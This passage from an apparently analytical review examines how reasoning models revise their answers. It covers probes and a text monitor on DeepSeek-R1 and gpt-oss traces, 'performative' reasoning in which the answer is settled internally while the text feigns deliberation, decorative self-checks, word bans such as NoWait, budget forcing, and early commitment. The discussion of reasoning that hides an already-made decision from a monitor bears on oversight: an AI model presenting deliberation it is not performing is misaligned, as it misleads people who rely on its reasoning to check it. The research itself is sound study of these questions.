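On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and the monitor's over the course of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss, at 0.435 and 0.227.

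Reasoning is "performative" when the model has settled on an answer internally but the text continues as if the model were still deciding. On one history question, the probe gave an option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning started. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Some of the gap on MMLU may exist because the monitor could decline to name an option until the trace clearly stated a choice.

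If "wait" were also part of the performance, it should be just as common in traces where the answer never changed. Boppana and colleagues sorted 522 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces by the probe's confidence, which stayed at 90% or higher throughout 215 of them. The monitor marked 2.0 turning points per 100 steps in these traces and 4.5 in the others. Most were reconsiderations. It labelled only 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 steps, respectively, as backtracking.

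Responses with more doubt about the answer therefore contain more revision. The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large probe shifts is stronger. If the traces in both groups were equally long, the confident ones would still contain about a quarter of all turning points. At those points, the model reconsiders an answer even though the probe never shows doubt about it.

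The link is weaker still for individual turning points, and a "wait" by itself is not a reliable sign that the answer is changing at that point. The team looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probability of the leading option between one step and the next, and checked whether a turning point occurred within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss the turning points tended to come before the shifts. Changing the threshold or the number of steps changed the results substantially. The link is clear in some individual cases. On one Python question, for example, DeepSeek-R1 identified a difference between Python versions and the probe switched options at about the same time.

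This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' experiments, in which readings on the value axis dropped sharply just before a backtracking phrase. But the two may measure different things, since the probe tracks which option is ahead and the value axis is closer to a measure of how well the attempt is going. A model could lose confidence in a derivation while the same option stayed ahead, which would lower the value without changing the probe's reading.

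The conflict could also come from differences in method. Jiang and colleagues averaged over more than 1,500 answers, which can reveal a small drop that a 20% threshold in a single trace would miss. They also used a different model, on AIME problems. Taking both measurements on the same traces would help to show whether the methods explain the conflict. If value regularly fell before a "wait" while the probabilities of the options stayed flat, most "waits" would express doubt about the reasoning rather than a change of answer.

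The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so when it was 95% confident, it was right about 95% of the time. Boppana and colleagues could therefore stop a trace once the probe was confident enough and use its prediction as the answer. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, gives the results for a 95% threshold in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*.

| Effect of stopping early | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
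|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 68% | 61% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 26% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 97% | 95% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 101% | 98% |

The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question out of 157. Even on MMLU, where the models seem able to answer most questions from the start, stopping early reduced accuracy by 3% to 5% of its original value. Some of the text after the probe reached high confidence was therefore still useful.

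### Checks that the model writes but doesn't use

A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have contributed to it, for example by outweighing an error elsewhere in the trace. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the numbers in a step by up to 3, making the model answer immediately after that step, and measuring how much the probability of its original answer changed.

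This test alone would treat many useful checks as useless. In the invented trace, line 5 already gives 14, so altering the check in line 6 would probably make no difference, even if the model uses both lines. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after also altering all the earlier steps. If the model uses the check, an intact line 6 should now pull it back towards 14. They average the two effects into a "True-Thinking Score":

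TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Here y* is the model's original final answer, s is the step, C is the text before it, and a prime marks an altered version. Suppose altering line 6 lowers the probability of 14 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier lines are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when those lines are altered too. The score is ½(0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, and almost all of it comes from the second difference. If the model instead followed the altered lines and ignored the check, the second difference would be zero and the score would be 0.005.

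Zhao and colleagues call steps below about that level "decorative". By this standard, about 12% of the self-checks were decorative in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 21% in Nemotron-1.5B, a small model from Nvidia. In one example, the model rounds the side of an octagon to 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait", recalculates it with more decimals and gets 4.14 again.

Most self-checks therefore had some effect, but 0.005 is a very low cut-off. When the team computed steering directions for Nemotron, steps that scored below 0.03 were practically indistinguishable from steps that scored zero. With a cut-off of 0.03, the decorative share would probably be larger.

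In a newer version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report that about 35% of all steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less on MATH problems. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations, so the figures don't measure what share of self-checks in larger models are decorative.

Some of the ignored checks contained what the model needed to answer correctly. The team collected cases in which the earlier steps were altered, the self-check was correct, and the model still gave a wrong answer. They steered the activations at the check towards those typical of high-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers.

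The score measures only a check's immediate effect on the answer, because the model is forced to answer right after the check. Without that interruption, a check that doesn't add up might lead to another "wait" and several lines of recalculation. The score can therefore misclassify such a check as decorative.

### Reversals without words

Answer changes seem much more common in a model that reasons without text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examined HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a word. The model can answer after any pass, so its leading option is visible at each one. It reversed its answer on 32% of questions, and its accuracy on those was 34% higher than on the rest.

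If the 34% is a relative difference, the model got about 52% of the questions with a reversal right and about 39% of the others. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't show that reversing caused the higher accuracy. If the model tends to start from a superficial match, it may have stuck with that match on many of the questions without a reversal.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% is a share of questions and the 2% in *First Try Matters* is a share of transitions. They also refer to different stages of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of more than 10,000 tokens before its first candidate, which was right about four times out of five. By then it may have dropped several answers that it never wrote down as candidates. The seemingly needless confirmations that follow may therefore come after real changes in its answer.

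### Waste or insurance

A high rate of confirmation doesn't by itself show that the checks are wasteful. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect checker would confirm 95% of them. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much compute they use and how much harm a missed error would do.

In Kang and colleagues' early-stopping test, Qwen3-8B generated about 4,500 tokens per question after its first candidate answer. This text raised accuracy by 3.8 points, so the model used about 119,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. Up to the first candidate, it used about 13,000 tokens per correct answer. Using nine times as many tokens may be reasonable for a calculation that an engineer will rely on, but it is hard to justify for a quiz question.

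An outcome reward doesn't penalise extra tokens, so even a small chance of repairing an error makes it worthwhile to continue. Goodfire similarly argues that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to continue when it is already confident.

The argument that the checks are wasteful is that they protect poorly against errors. Kang and colleagues count a transition as confirmatory even when the model repeats a wrong answer, so in those cases the check was needed and failed. Such failures are unsurprising when a model repeats the same calculation from the same misreading of the problem. Zhao and colleagues showed that some checks have almost no influence on the answer, whatever their result.

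Long and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much rechecking is waste, because they blocked some rechecks and kept others. This saved 70% to 75% as many tokens as blocking every recheck, with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the tokens these three models spent on rechecking in competition mathematics therefore seem to be waste, and the remaining rechecks provide nearly all of the benefit.

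Predicting which rechecks will correct the answer is harder. Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether a correction was likely, and let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate answer when it was. This recovered only 0.9 of the 3.8 points lost by stopping at the first. Whether a step needs checking probably depends more on the step than on the question. That may be why Long and colleagues lost less, since they based their decision on the lines just before each recheck.

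## Whether revising raises accuracy

Comparing the accuracy of traces that contain a revision with the accuracy of traces that don't can make revising look harmful even when it helps, because models revise more when a problem is hard. Here is an invented example with 2,000 traces, half on easy problems and half on hard ones.

| Problems | Unrevised traces | Correct | Revised traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
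| Easy | 900 | 810 (90%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) |

Revised traces are more accurate than unrevised ones by 5 percentage points on easy problems and by 10 on hard ones, but less accurate by 46.5 points when all problems are pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. The reversal occurs because nine-tenths of the revised traces come from hard problems, so the pooled figures in the bottom row mostly compare hard problems with easy ones.

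Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this bias but leaves another. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it makes no early slip, and 76 of those reach the right answer. It slips in the other 20. It revises in 10 of these and gets five right, and it carries on without revising in the other 10 and gets none right. The revised traces are then 50% correct and the unrevised ones 84% (76 out of 90), even though revising raised the number of right answers from 76 to 81. The revised traces do worse because all of them had an early slip, just as treated patients can fare worse than untreated ones because they were often sicker to begin with. A fair comparison would include only the traces with an early slip, where revising raises accuracy from 0% to 50%, but researchers seldom know which traces those are.

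### Shifts in newly trained models

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Every 50 steps, they collected eight traces per problem at four sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. They trained the smallest model separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They used only mathematics for the two larger models, and MATH-500 as the mathematics test.

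A trace contains a "shift" if it has an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "that's wrong", and materially changes the earlier plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had materially changed, and the team recorded no shift when the verdict was unclear. Their guide for human annotators excludes small arithmetic fixes. Shifts are therefore mostly backtracking or switches of approach, and correcting a sign, as in line 5 of the invented trace, would probably not count.

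By this definition, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. However, about 83% of the shifted traces were attempts at Rush Hour puzzles, which this model almost never solved, with or without a shift. When Rush Hour is excluded, accuracy is about 15% with a shift and 28% without one.

Differences in difficulty among math problems matter too. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for them using a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares traces on the same problem by giving each problem its own baseline.

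| Model, on MATH-500 | Traces with a shift | Raw difference in accuracy | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

The adjustment removes between 55% and 78% of the difference, so more than half of the apparent harm from shifting came from which problems the models shifted on. Shifted traces still did worse in all three models after the adjustment. In the crosswords, however, shifted traces did better by 10.5 points before the adjustment and by 3.3 points after it, and the smaller difference could be chance.

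For the smallest model, the size of the effect in mathematics is uncertain. When the team analysed each temperature separately, the estimates ranged from −0.3 to −6.2 points, all smaller in magnitude than the −8.3 points for the temperatures together. Only the separate analyses control for the stage of training, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Fixed effects can't remove the bias that arises when shifts are more common in traces that have already gone wrong, and the prompts in this study probably made that bias stronger. The crossword prompt told the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any check failed, and the maths prompt told it to repeat its steps if it found an error. A model that follows these instructions shifts mainly in traces that have gone wrong.

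The maths prompt also set a hard cap of 750 output tokens, so a model that drops its first approach after 500 tokens has little room to complete another. By comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote about 15,000 tokens per problem in the tests by Kang and colleagues. The results may therefore apply more to changing plans with little space left than to revision in long traces.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their data support the first half of this. But a revision can be a symptom of trouble and also a partial remedy for it, as in the example of the 100 attempts, and the regression can't distinguish a useless shift from one that rescues some failing traces.

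The term "Aha!" moment is reserved for shifts in reasoning that meet stricter conditions. Every earlier checkpoint of the model must have mostly failed on the problem and seldom shifted, and at the current checkpoint, traces with a shift must succeed more often than traces overall. Such events were very rare, and several of the printed examples depend on a single correct trace out of eight, which was also the only one with a shift.

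### Conflicting figures for DeepSeek-R1

The three trained models revise much less than the best-known reasoning models, so the team also tested DeepSeek-R1. The paper gives two incompatible shift rates for it on MATH-500. The main text gives 0.00% to 0.25%, which is too low to compare accuracy reliably, while a summary table gives 4.96%. The breakdown by temperature supports the table, with about 200 shifted traces out of 4,000 at each setting (4.70% to 5.17%). In that breakdown, 17% to 25% of shifted traces were correct, compared with 53% to 56% of the others, before any adjustment for difficulty.

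The higher rate is more likely to be correct, but it can't be taken as DeepSeek-R1's normal rate. The model solved just over half of the MATH-500 problems in this test, whereas Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% accuracy for a smaller model distilled from it. Something in the set-up, perhaps the cap on length, must have kept DeepSeek-R1 from reasoning as it usually does. The judge also read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, roughly a thousand tokens, so it would have missed any later shift.

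Two figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are also inconsistent. A search for cue phrases alone flagged 1.2% of its maths traces at a temperature of 0.7, but the main analysis found shifts in 2.2% of them. Since every shift requires a cue, the search should have flagged at least 2.2%. Shifted traces have low accuracy under each detection method, but the exact rates may be unreliable.

### A second pass that begins with "Wait"

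d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on when the model chooses to revise. They recorded a first answer to every problem, then queried the model again with an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the smallest model, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, or by 8.41 points. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and practically zero on Rush Hour.

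Dividing these counts by the number of answers that were wrong or right to begin with shows how well the models separated the two.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Revising raised its accuracy only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 14 points. Qwen2.5-7B was better at keeping right answers and changing wrong ones, while Llama was worse and lost 4.19 points overall. The team ran the larger models on only part of the data because of the cost.

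The paper reports no second pass without the added sentence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from "Wait". Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because retrying a problem should, on average, spoil as many answers as it corrects. But a second pass gives the model up to 750 more tokens. If the model can see its first attempt, it can finish a calculation that the token cap cut short, and a neutral sentence such as "Let me continue" might have helped as much.

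On a larger set of maths traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the fifth with the highest first-pass entropy and by 5.8 points in the rest. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take this as evidence that reconsideration works best when the model is uncertain. Some of the difference would probably appear without any cue, because some of the high-entropy first attempts went badly by chance, and those tend to improve on any retry. Entropy had no significant relation to second-pass accuracy in a regression that controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, but a smaller follow-up with three differently worded cues did find a strong relation.

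The models' own shifts didn't help even when entropy was high. Among the smallest model's most uncertain maths traces, those with a shift were right 7.4 percentage points less often than those without one.

### A study with the opposite sign

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that traces with self-correction are more accurate. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which answer questions about images. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours in each trace, including planning, self-correction and expressions of doubt. For each behaviour b, the team calculated its lift:

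Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Self-correction was associated with accuracy 12.4 points higher in text-only models and 20.1 points higher in models that also read images. A further analysis controlled for difficulty by sampling eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and comparing traces on the same problem. The difference was then 26.7 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 7.8 points for the version without reasoning training.

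The difference in definitions could explain some of the disagreement with *The Illusion of Insight*. Nyandwi and colleagues count any revision or correction of a previous step, so the corrected sign in line 5 of the invented trace would qualify. A model that fixes a small slip usually ends up in a better position than one that discards its whole plan. The models also differ. A Qwen3 reasoning model has learned from many long traces, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's models had to finish within 750 tokens.

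Nyandwi and colleagues may also have raised the lift by showing the judge the correct answer along with the trace. When a trace changes a 6 to a 14, a judge given 14 as the correct answer may be more likely to label the change a self-correction. The team checked the judge's labels against other models' labels and by hand, and found good agreement on self-correction, but the other judges could share the bias if they also saw the answer.

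The risk is greater for "confidence calibration", one of the behaviours with the highest lift. A trace gets this label when the certainty the model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. In text-only models, traces with the label were right 99.6% of the time and traces without it 20.0%, a lift of +79.6 points. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong will usually find the reasoning weak and the confidence misplaced, so the label may be little more than a record of whether the answer was right.

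Nyandwi and colleagues' main claim, the "Amplification-Lift Gap", is that reasoning models do much more of some behaviours than comparable models without reasoning training, but these aren't the behaviours with the highest lift. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of traces from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% from the others. Expressions of doubt increased even more, yet their lift was −13.9 points in text-only models. Confidence calibration hardly changed. The increases are solid and match what Kou and colleagues found about the word "wait". The ranking by lift is less secure, because knowledge of the answer could influence some labels much more than others.

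The gap already existed in versions of OLMo-3 that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the version fine-tuned on ordinary answers.

Lift has the same weakness as d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's regression, since it compares traces that may have been in different states before the revision. Nyandwi and colleagues partly address this by looking only at traces where the judge found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error. Among these, traces with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. This is close to the fair comparison in the 100-attempts example, although the failures were not equally serious and the judge marked them after seeing the answer.

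How often models recovered from a failure depended on the task. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained a failure, and models without reasoning training did so in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, reasoning models recovered in 11.1% of such traces and the other models in 24.5%. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that answering these questions depends on quickly recognizing an argument's form, which extra deliberation can disrupt.

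The lift of self-correction also shrank as models grew. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, it fell from +30.0 points in a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters to +5.9 points in one with 32 billion. The larger model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its traces. If this trend continues, self-correction in a very large model will be of little use for predicting which of its answers are right.

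### Banning the words

Experiments that remove revision apply the same rule to every trace, so they avoid the problem that traces with revisions may already have been going wrong. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called NoWait. To choose which words to remove, the researchers ran QwQ-32B on AIME problems and collected words that frequently mark a new stretch of reasoning. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "again", as well as the common words "but", "however" and "now".

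For each model, they listed every token in its vocabulary that contains one of these words, then removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". During generation, they set the scores of the listed tokens to a large negative number. This reduced the probability of those tokens almost to zero, so the model had to continue with something else.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ban for three reasoning models on competition mathematics. AMC is easier than AIME.

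| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four, with an average gain of about 1.2 points. Most of the changes are small for this number of questions. AIME has 30 problems a year and the team ran each one five times, so a change of 2 points is three attempts out of 150. The scoring also counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, so the ban may have raised accuracy partly by helping long traces finish.

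Other models lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, wrote 40% to 60% fewer tokens with the ban, and its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, most of all on EMMA-mini, where it dropped from 34.75% to 27.5%. The paper's claim that NoWait preserves a model's usefulness fits the three large text models much better than Kimi-VL.

The ban also harmed three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On the AMC problems, they lost about as much accuracy as Qwen3-32B, but they fell behind it by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, because the smaller models learned from other models' traces through distillation, while Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. But the difference in size could also explain it. Hwang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the training explanation,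 since a similar ban harmed a distilled model as large as Qwen3-32B, although it didn't harm another fine-tuned model of that size.

The main difficulty in interpreting NoWait is that banning words doesn't prevent revision, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discards a false root after factoring an equation, then checks its solution against both original equations. Without the ban, the model derives much the same algebra five times. They give only individual cases and don't count how many checks remained, so it is unclear how much less the models revised.

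A shorter trace can also omit useful reasoning along with needless checks. In another example, a model watches a video of an experiment and has to say how a pendulum's energy changes. The original trace takes 2,119 tokens and discusses conservation of energy. The trace under the ban takes 445 tokens. Its printed excerpt describes the video and gives the same answer without mentioning energy. Wang and colleagues present the shorter trace as more direct reasoning, but the model may have guessed.

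### Adding the word instead

Budget forcing does the reverse of NoWait. It was introduced in 2025 with s1-32B, the predecessor of the s1.1-32B model that Hwang and colleagues tested. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the end-of-reasoning token and appends "Wait", so the model continues. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

NoWait and budget forcing can both maintain or raise accuracy without contradicting each other. NoWait removes interruptions throughout the traces of models that write many thousands of tokens. Budget forcing adds one at the end of a trace, in a model that was trained on only about a thousand examples and may have stopped too early. An extra check can help a model that stops early more than a fiftieth check helps one that rarely stops. Budget forcing also makes the model reason for longer, so any gain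 could come from the extra text rather than the added word.

The tokens used for further revision could instead be used for a fresh attempt. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) compares these options on geometry problems, using vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several separate attempts, improved accuracy, but encouraging "aha" behaviour was not enough to do so. The paper suggests that these models are poor at verifying their own answers. Voting avoids this weakness because the right answer only has to be the most common one, whereas a model revising within a single trace has to recognise which of its answers is right.

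### Stated doubt and particular words

If banning "wait" does little harm because models express the same thing in other words, then a sentence's content matters more than its opening, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They distinguish the steps that carry out a solution from "epistemic verbalization", text in which the model states doubt about its own reasoning. They see "wait" as only a common surface sign of such doubt. In the reasoning traces they examined, "maybe", "actually", "perhaps" and "might" often accompanied the doubt too. NoWait bans "maybe" but not the other three.

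They express the benefit of stated doubt as an inequality:

H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s)

Y is the answer, s is the text so far, v is a statement of doubt, and H is entropy, here the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The inequality means that taking one more statement into account can't increase the uncertainty on average. The average uncertainty falls only if v carries new information about Y. Kim and colleagues argue that it does, because v reveals an internal assessment that would otherwise have no influence on the rest of the trace.

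A model computes its internal assessment of an answer from the text already written, so the assessment can't contain evidence about the correct answer that the text lacks. Later tokens can also draw on the activations at earlier ones, so a doubt may influence them even if the model never writes it down. Writing the doubt down can still help by changing what the model computes next, for example by making a recheck more likely.

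The experiment is more convincing than the theory. Kim and colleagues took failed traces from two Qwen3 base models, cut them after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and let the models continue, either with nothing added or after a short phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." or "Wait, is that correct?" The phrases don't identify any error, yet with them the models recovered around 15% of the failed traces. Without a phrase, recovery dropped almost to zero when the trace was cut at 90%. The phrases differed little in their effect, though those that began with "Wait" did slightly better.

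Unlike the second pass in *The Illusion of Insight*, this test includes continuations without a cue, so it shows that the phrases did more than give the model another chance. But it doesn't include a neutral phrase, and near the end of a trace almost any sentence that keeps the model from finishing might give it room to find the error. The test also starts only from failed traces, so it can't measure how many right answers the same phrases would turn wrong. A model that was right 70% of the time and recovered 15% of its failures would gain 4.5 points, but turning more than 6.4% of its right answers wrong would erase that gain. All three models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried a second time exceeded that rate.

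Kim and colleagues also studied doubts that models express unprompted. They call a correction reactive if it follows a visible contradiction or failed check, and proactive if the model questions a step when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Proactive corrections made up 22% to 35% of the successful corrections in four reasoning models and were almost absent in models without reasoning training. But on average across the four models, only 24.4% of the doubts behind such corrections occurred in traces that were wrong. The team argues that even a poor signal is useful for errors that produce no contradiction.

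The 24.4% figure alone doesn't show that the models express doubt more often when a trace has gone wrong. If about a quarter of all traces had gone wrong by the points where the models expressed doubt, doubts placed at random would have produced about the same figure. Testing this requires the share of traces that had gone wrong by similar points where the models expressed no doubt.

Nyandwi and colleagues' results fit the idea that expressing doubt raises accuracy only if the model acts on it. On the same problem, traces from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B that expressed doubt were no more accurate than those that didn't (a difference of +0.6 points), while traces with self-correction were much more accurate. A model can write "maybe" in every line without testing anything. Kim and colleagues report that about 800 training examples are enough to teach a model to state doubt or to suppress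 the habit, which suggests that the habit is easy to acquire. Hwang and colleagues' comparison of two fine-tuned models suggests that using it well may be harder.

### Useful in training, removable afterwards

Gandhi and colleagues found that priming a small model with examples of backtracking greatly improved what it learned from reinforcement learning. But banning the words that usually signal backtracking had little effect on large models, and *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that cutting the rate of backtracking roughly in half left accuracy unchanged. These findings are compatible if backtracking helps a model find right answers during training, and the training then makes those answers easier to reach without backtracking.

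Backtracking can help during training by making it much less likely that every trace in a group fails. Suppose a model playing Countdown finds a working combination on 10% of its tries. If it makes one try per trace, the chance that all eight traces in a GRPO group fail is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the model learns nothing from such a group because there is no success to reinforce. If it can backtrack and make four independent tries per trace, each trace succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the chance that all eight fail drops to about 3%.

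In reinforcement learning, each success makes the whole trace more likely, including the combination that finally worked and the steps that led to it. Over time, the model should reach good combinations sooner and need fewer retries. Kang and colleagues found such an effect when fine-tuning on finished traces. Training on traces with several candidate answers improved accuracy mainly through better first candidates and hardly at all through later corrections. But nobody has yet shown in a single reinforcement learning run that the model needs backtracking early on and can do without it by the end.

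The explanation also has limits, because some tasks require search however well a model has learned. In Countdown, even a skilled player usually has to try several combinations, and in Cai and colleagues' experiments the models did best when training started with examples that contained at least one backtrack. Completely preventing backtracking would probably reduce accuracy far more in Countdown than on a familiar type of algebra problem. The tests that removed backtracking have mostly used competition mathematics and questions about images, which a model can often solve with one good method.

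Much of the apparent conflict also arises because the removal experiments block only some of the revising. NoWait blocks a list of words but leaves other ways of checking open, and the ablation leaves about half of the backtracking in place. Long and colleagues' results suggest why such partial removal often has little effect on accuracy, since most of the blocked rechecks would have found no error. For the large models trained through reinforcement learning, the evidence supports only the claim that they can lose many of their revisions on these benchmarks with little change in accuracy. The smaller distilled models lost more accuracy as the problems got harder, so at least some of those revisions still helped them.

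## Settling on an answer too early

Revision can improve an answer only while later text can still change it. In many traces the model settles on an answer well before the end, which does no harm if the answer is right. For example, Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often seems to have the answer to a recall question before it starts reasoning.

Settling early is a failure of revision in two other cases. A model may fix on a wrong answer and spend the rest of the trace arguing for it, or it may make an early mistake and build on it without noticing. On the problem in the invented trace, a model that favoured 6 from the start might look for reasons why 6 is the larger number. A model with no early favourite might reach 6 through the sign error in line 4 and, without the "wait" in line 5, give it as the answer.

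A model that settles on an answer too early can also be relying on an invalid step. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for locating failures in long traces, identifies answers that models gave before their own working supported them. On one set of puzzles, 44% of these answers depended on an earlier invalid step, and on another set 38% did.

### Commitment time

Commitment time is the first checkpoint from which the final answer stays top-ranked. To measure it on a multiple-choice question, researchers cut a finished trace at fixed points and have the model score every option at each one. They turn the score s(o) of each option o into a probability:

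P(o) = exp s(o) / Σ exp s(o′)

The sum runs over all the options. Here is an invented example in which A is right and the model ends up choosing B.

| Share of the trace read | A (right) | B (final answer) | C | D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 | A |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | B |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.14 | A |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.12 | B |
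| 100% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.04 | B |

B leads at 25% but loses the lead at 50%, so the commitment time is 75%. If B had still led at 50%, the commitment time would have been 25%. The measure uses only the ranking, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.7.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, applied this measure to image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. They call a commitment premature if it comes at or before the midpoint of the trace. Averaged over five sets of questions, 33.8% of the errors involved a premature commitment. Before the reasoning began, the right option averaged 0.285 and the wrong option 0.268. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option was ahead, at 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end.

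An average lead of 0.019 is small for a commitment, although the average could hide confident choices in some traces. The figure also covers only errors, so it can't show whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also differs from typical reasoning models because it writes out some reasoning when prompted but has not learned to produce long traces with many rechecks.

For models that do write long traces, the best measurements come from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026). They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence the most. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, this sentence typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the problem set, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

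Text after the jump had little influence on the answer. When the team altered 20% of the numbers after the jump in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in only 61%.

However, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly all of them must therefore have ended with the right answer. The results show that answers settle early in successful reasoning too, so committing early is not in itself a sign of failure.

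### Reasoning that leaves the answer where it was

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, its reasoning may be worse, because the answer no longer depends on the reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* with two 32-billion-parameter models. At eleven evenly spaced points in each trace, they made the model answer several times and recorded the share of answers that matched its final one. They counted a trace as prematurely confident if this share didn't clearly rise along the trace (a rank correlation with position below 0.4). OpenAI's o3-mini then checked each statement in the trace for logical flaws.

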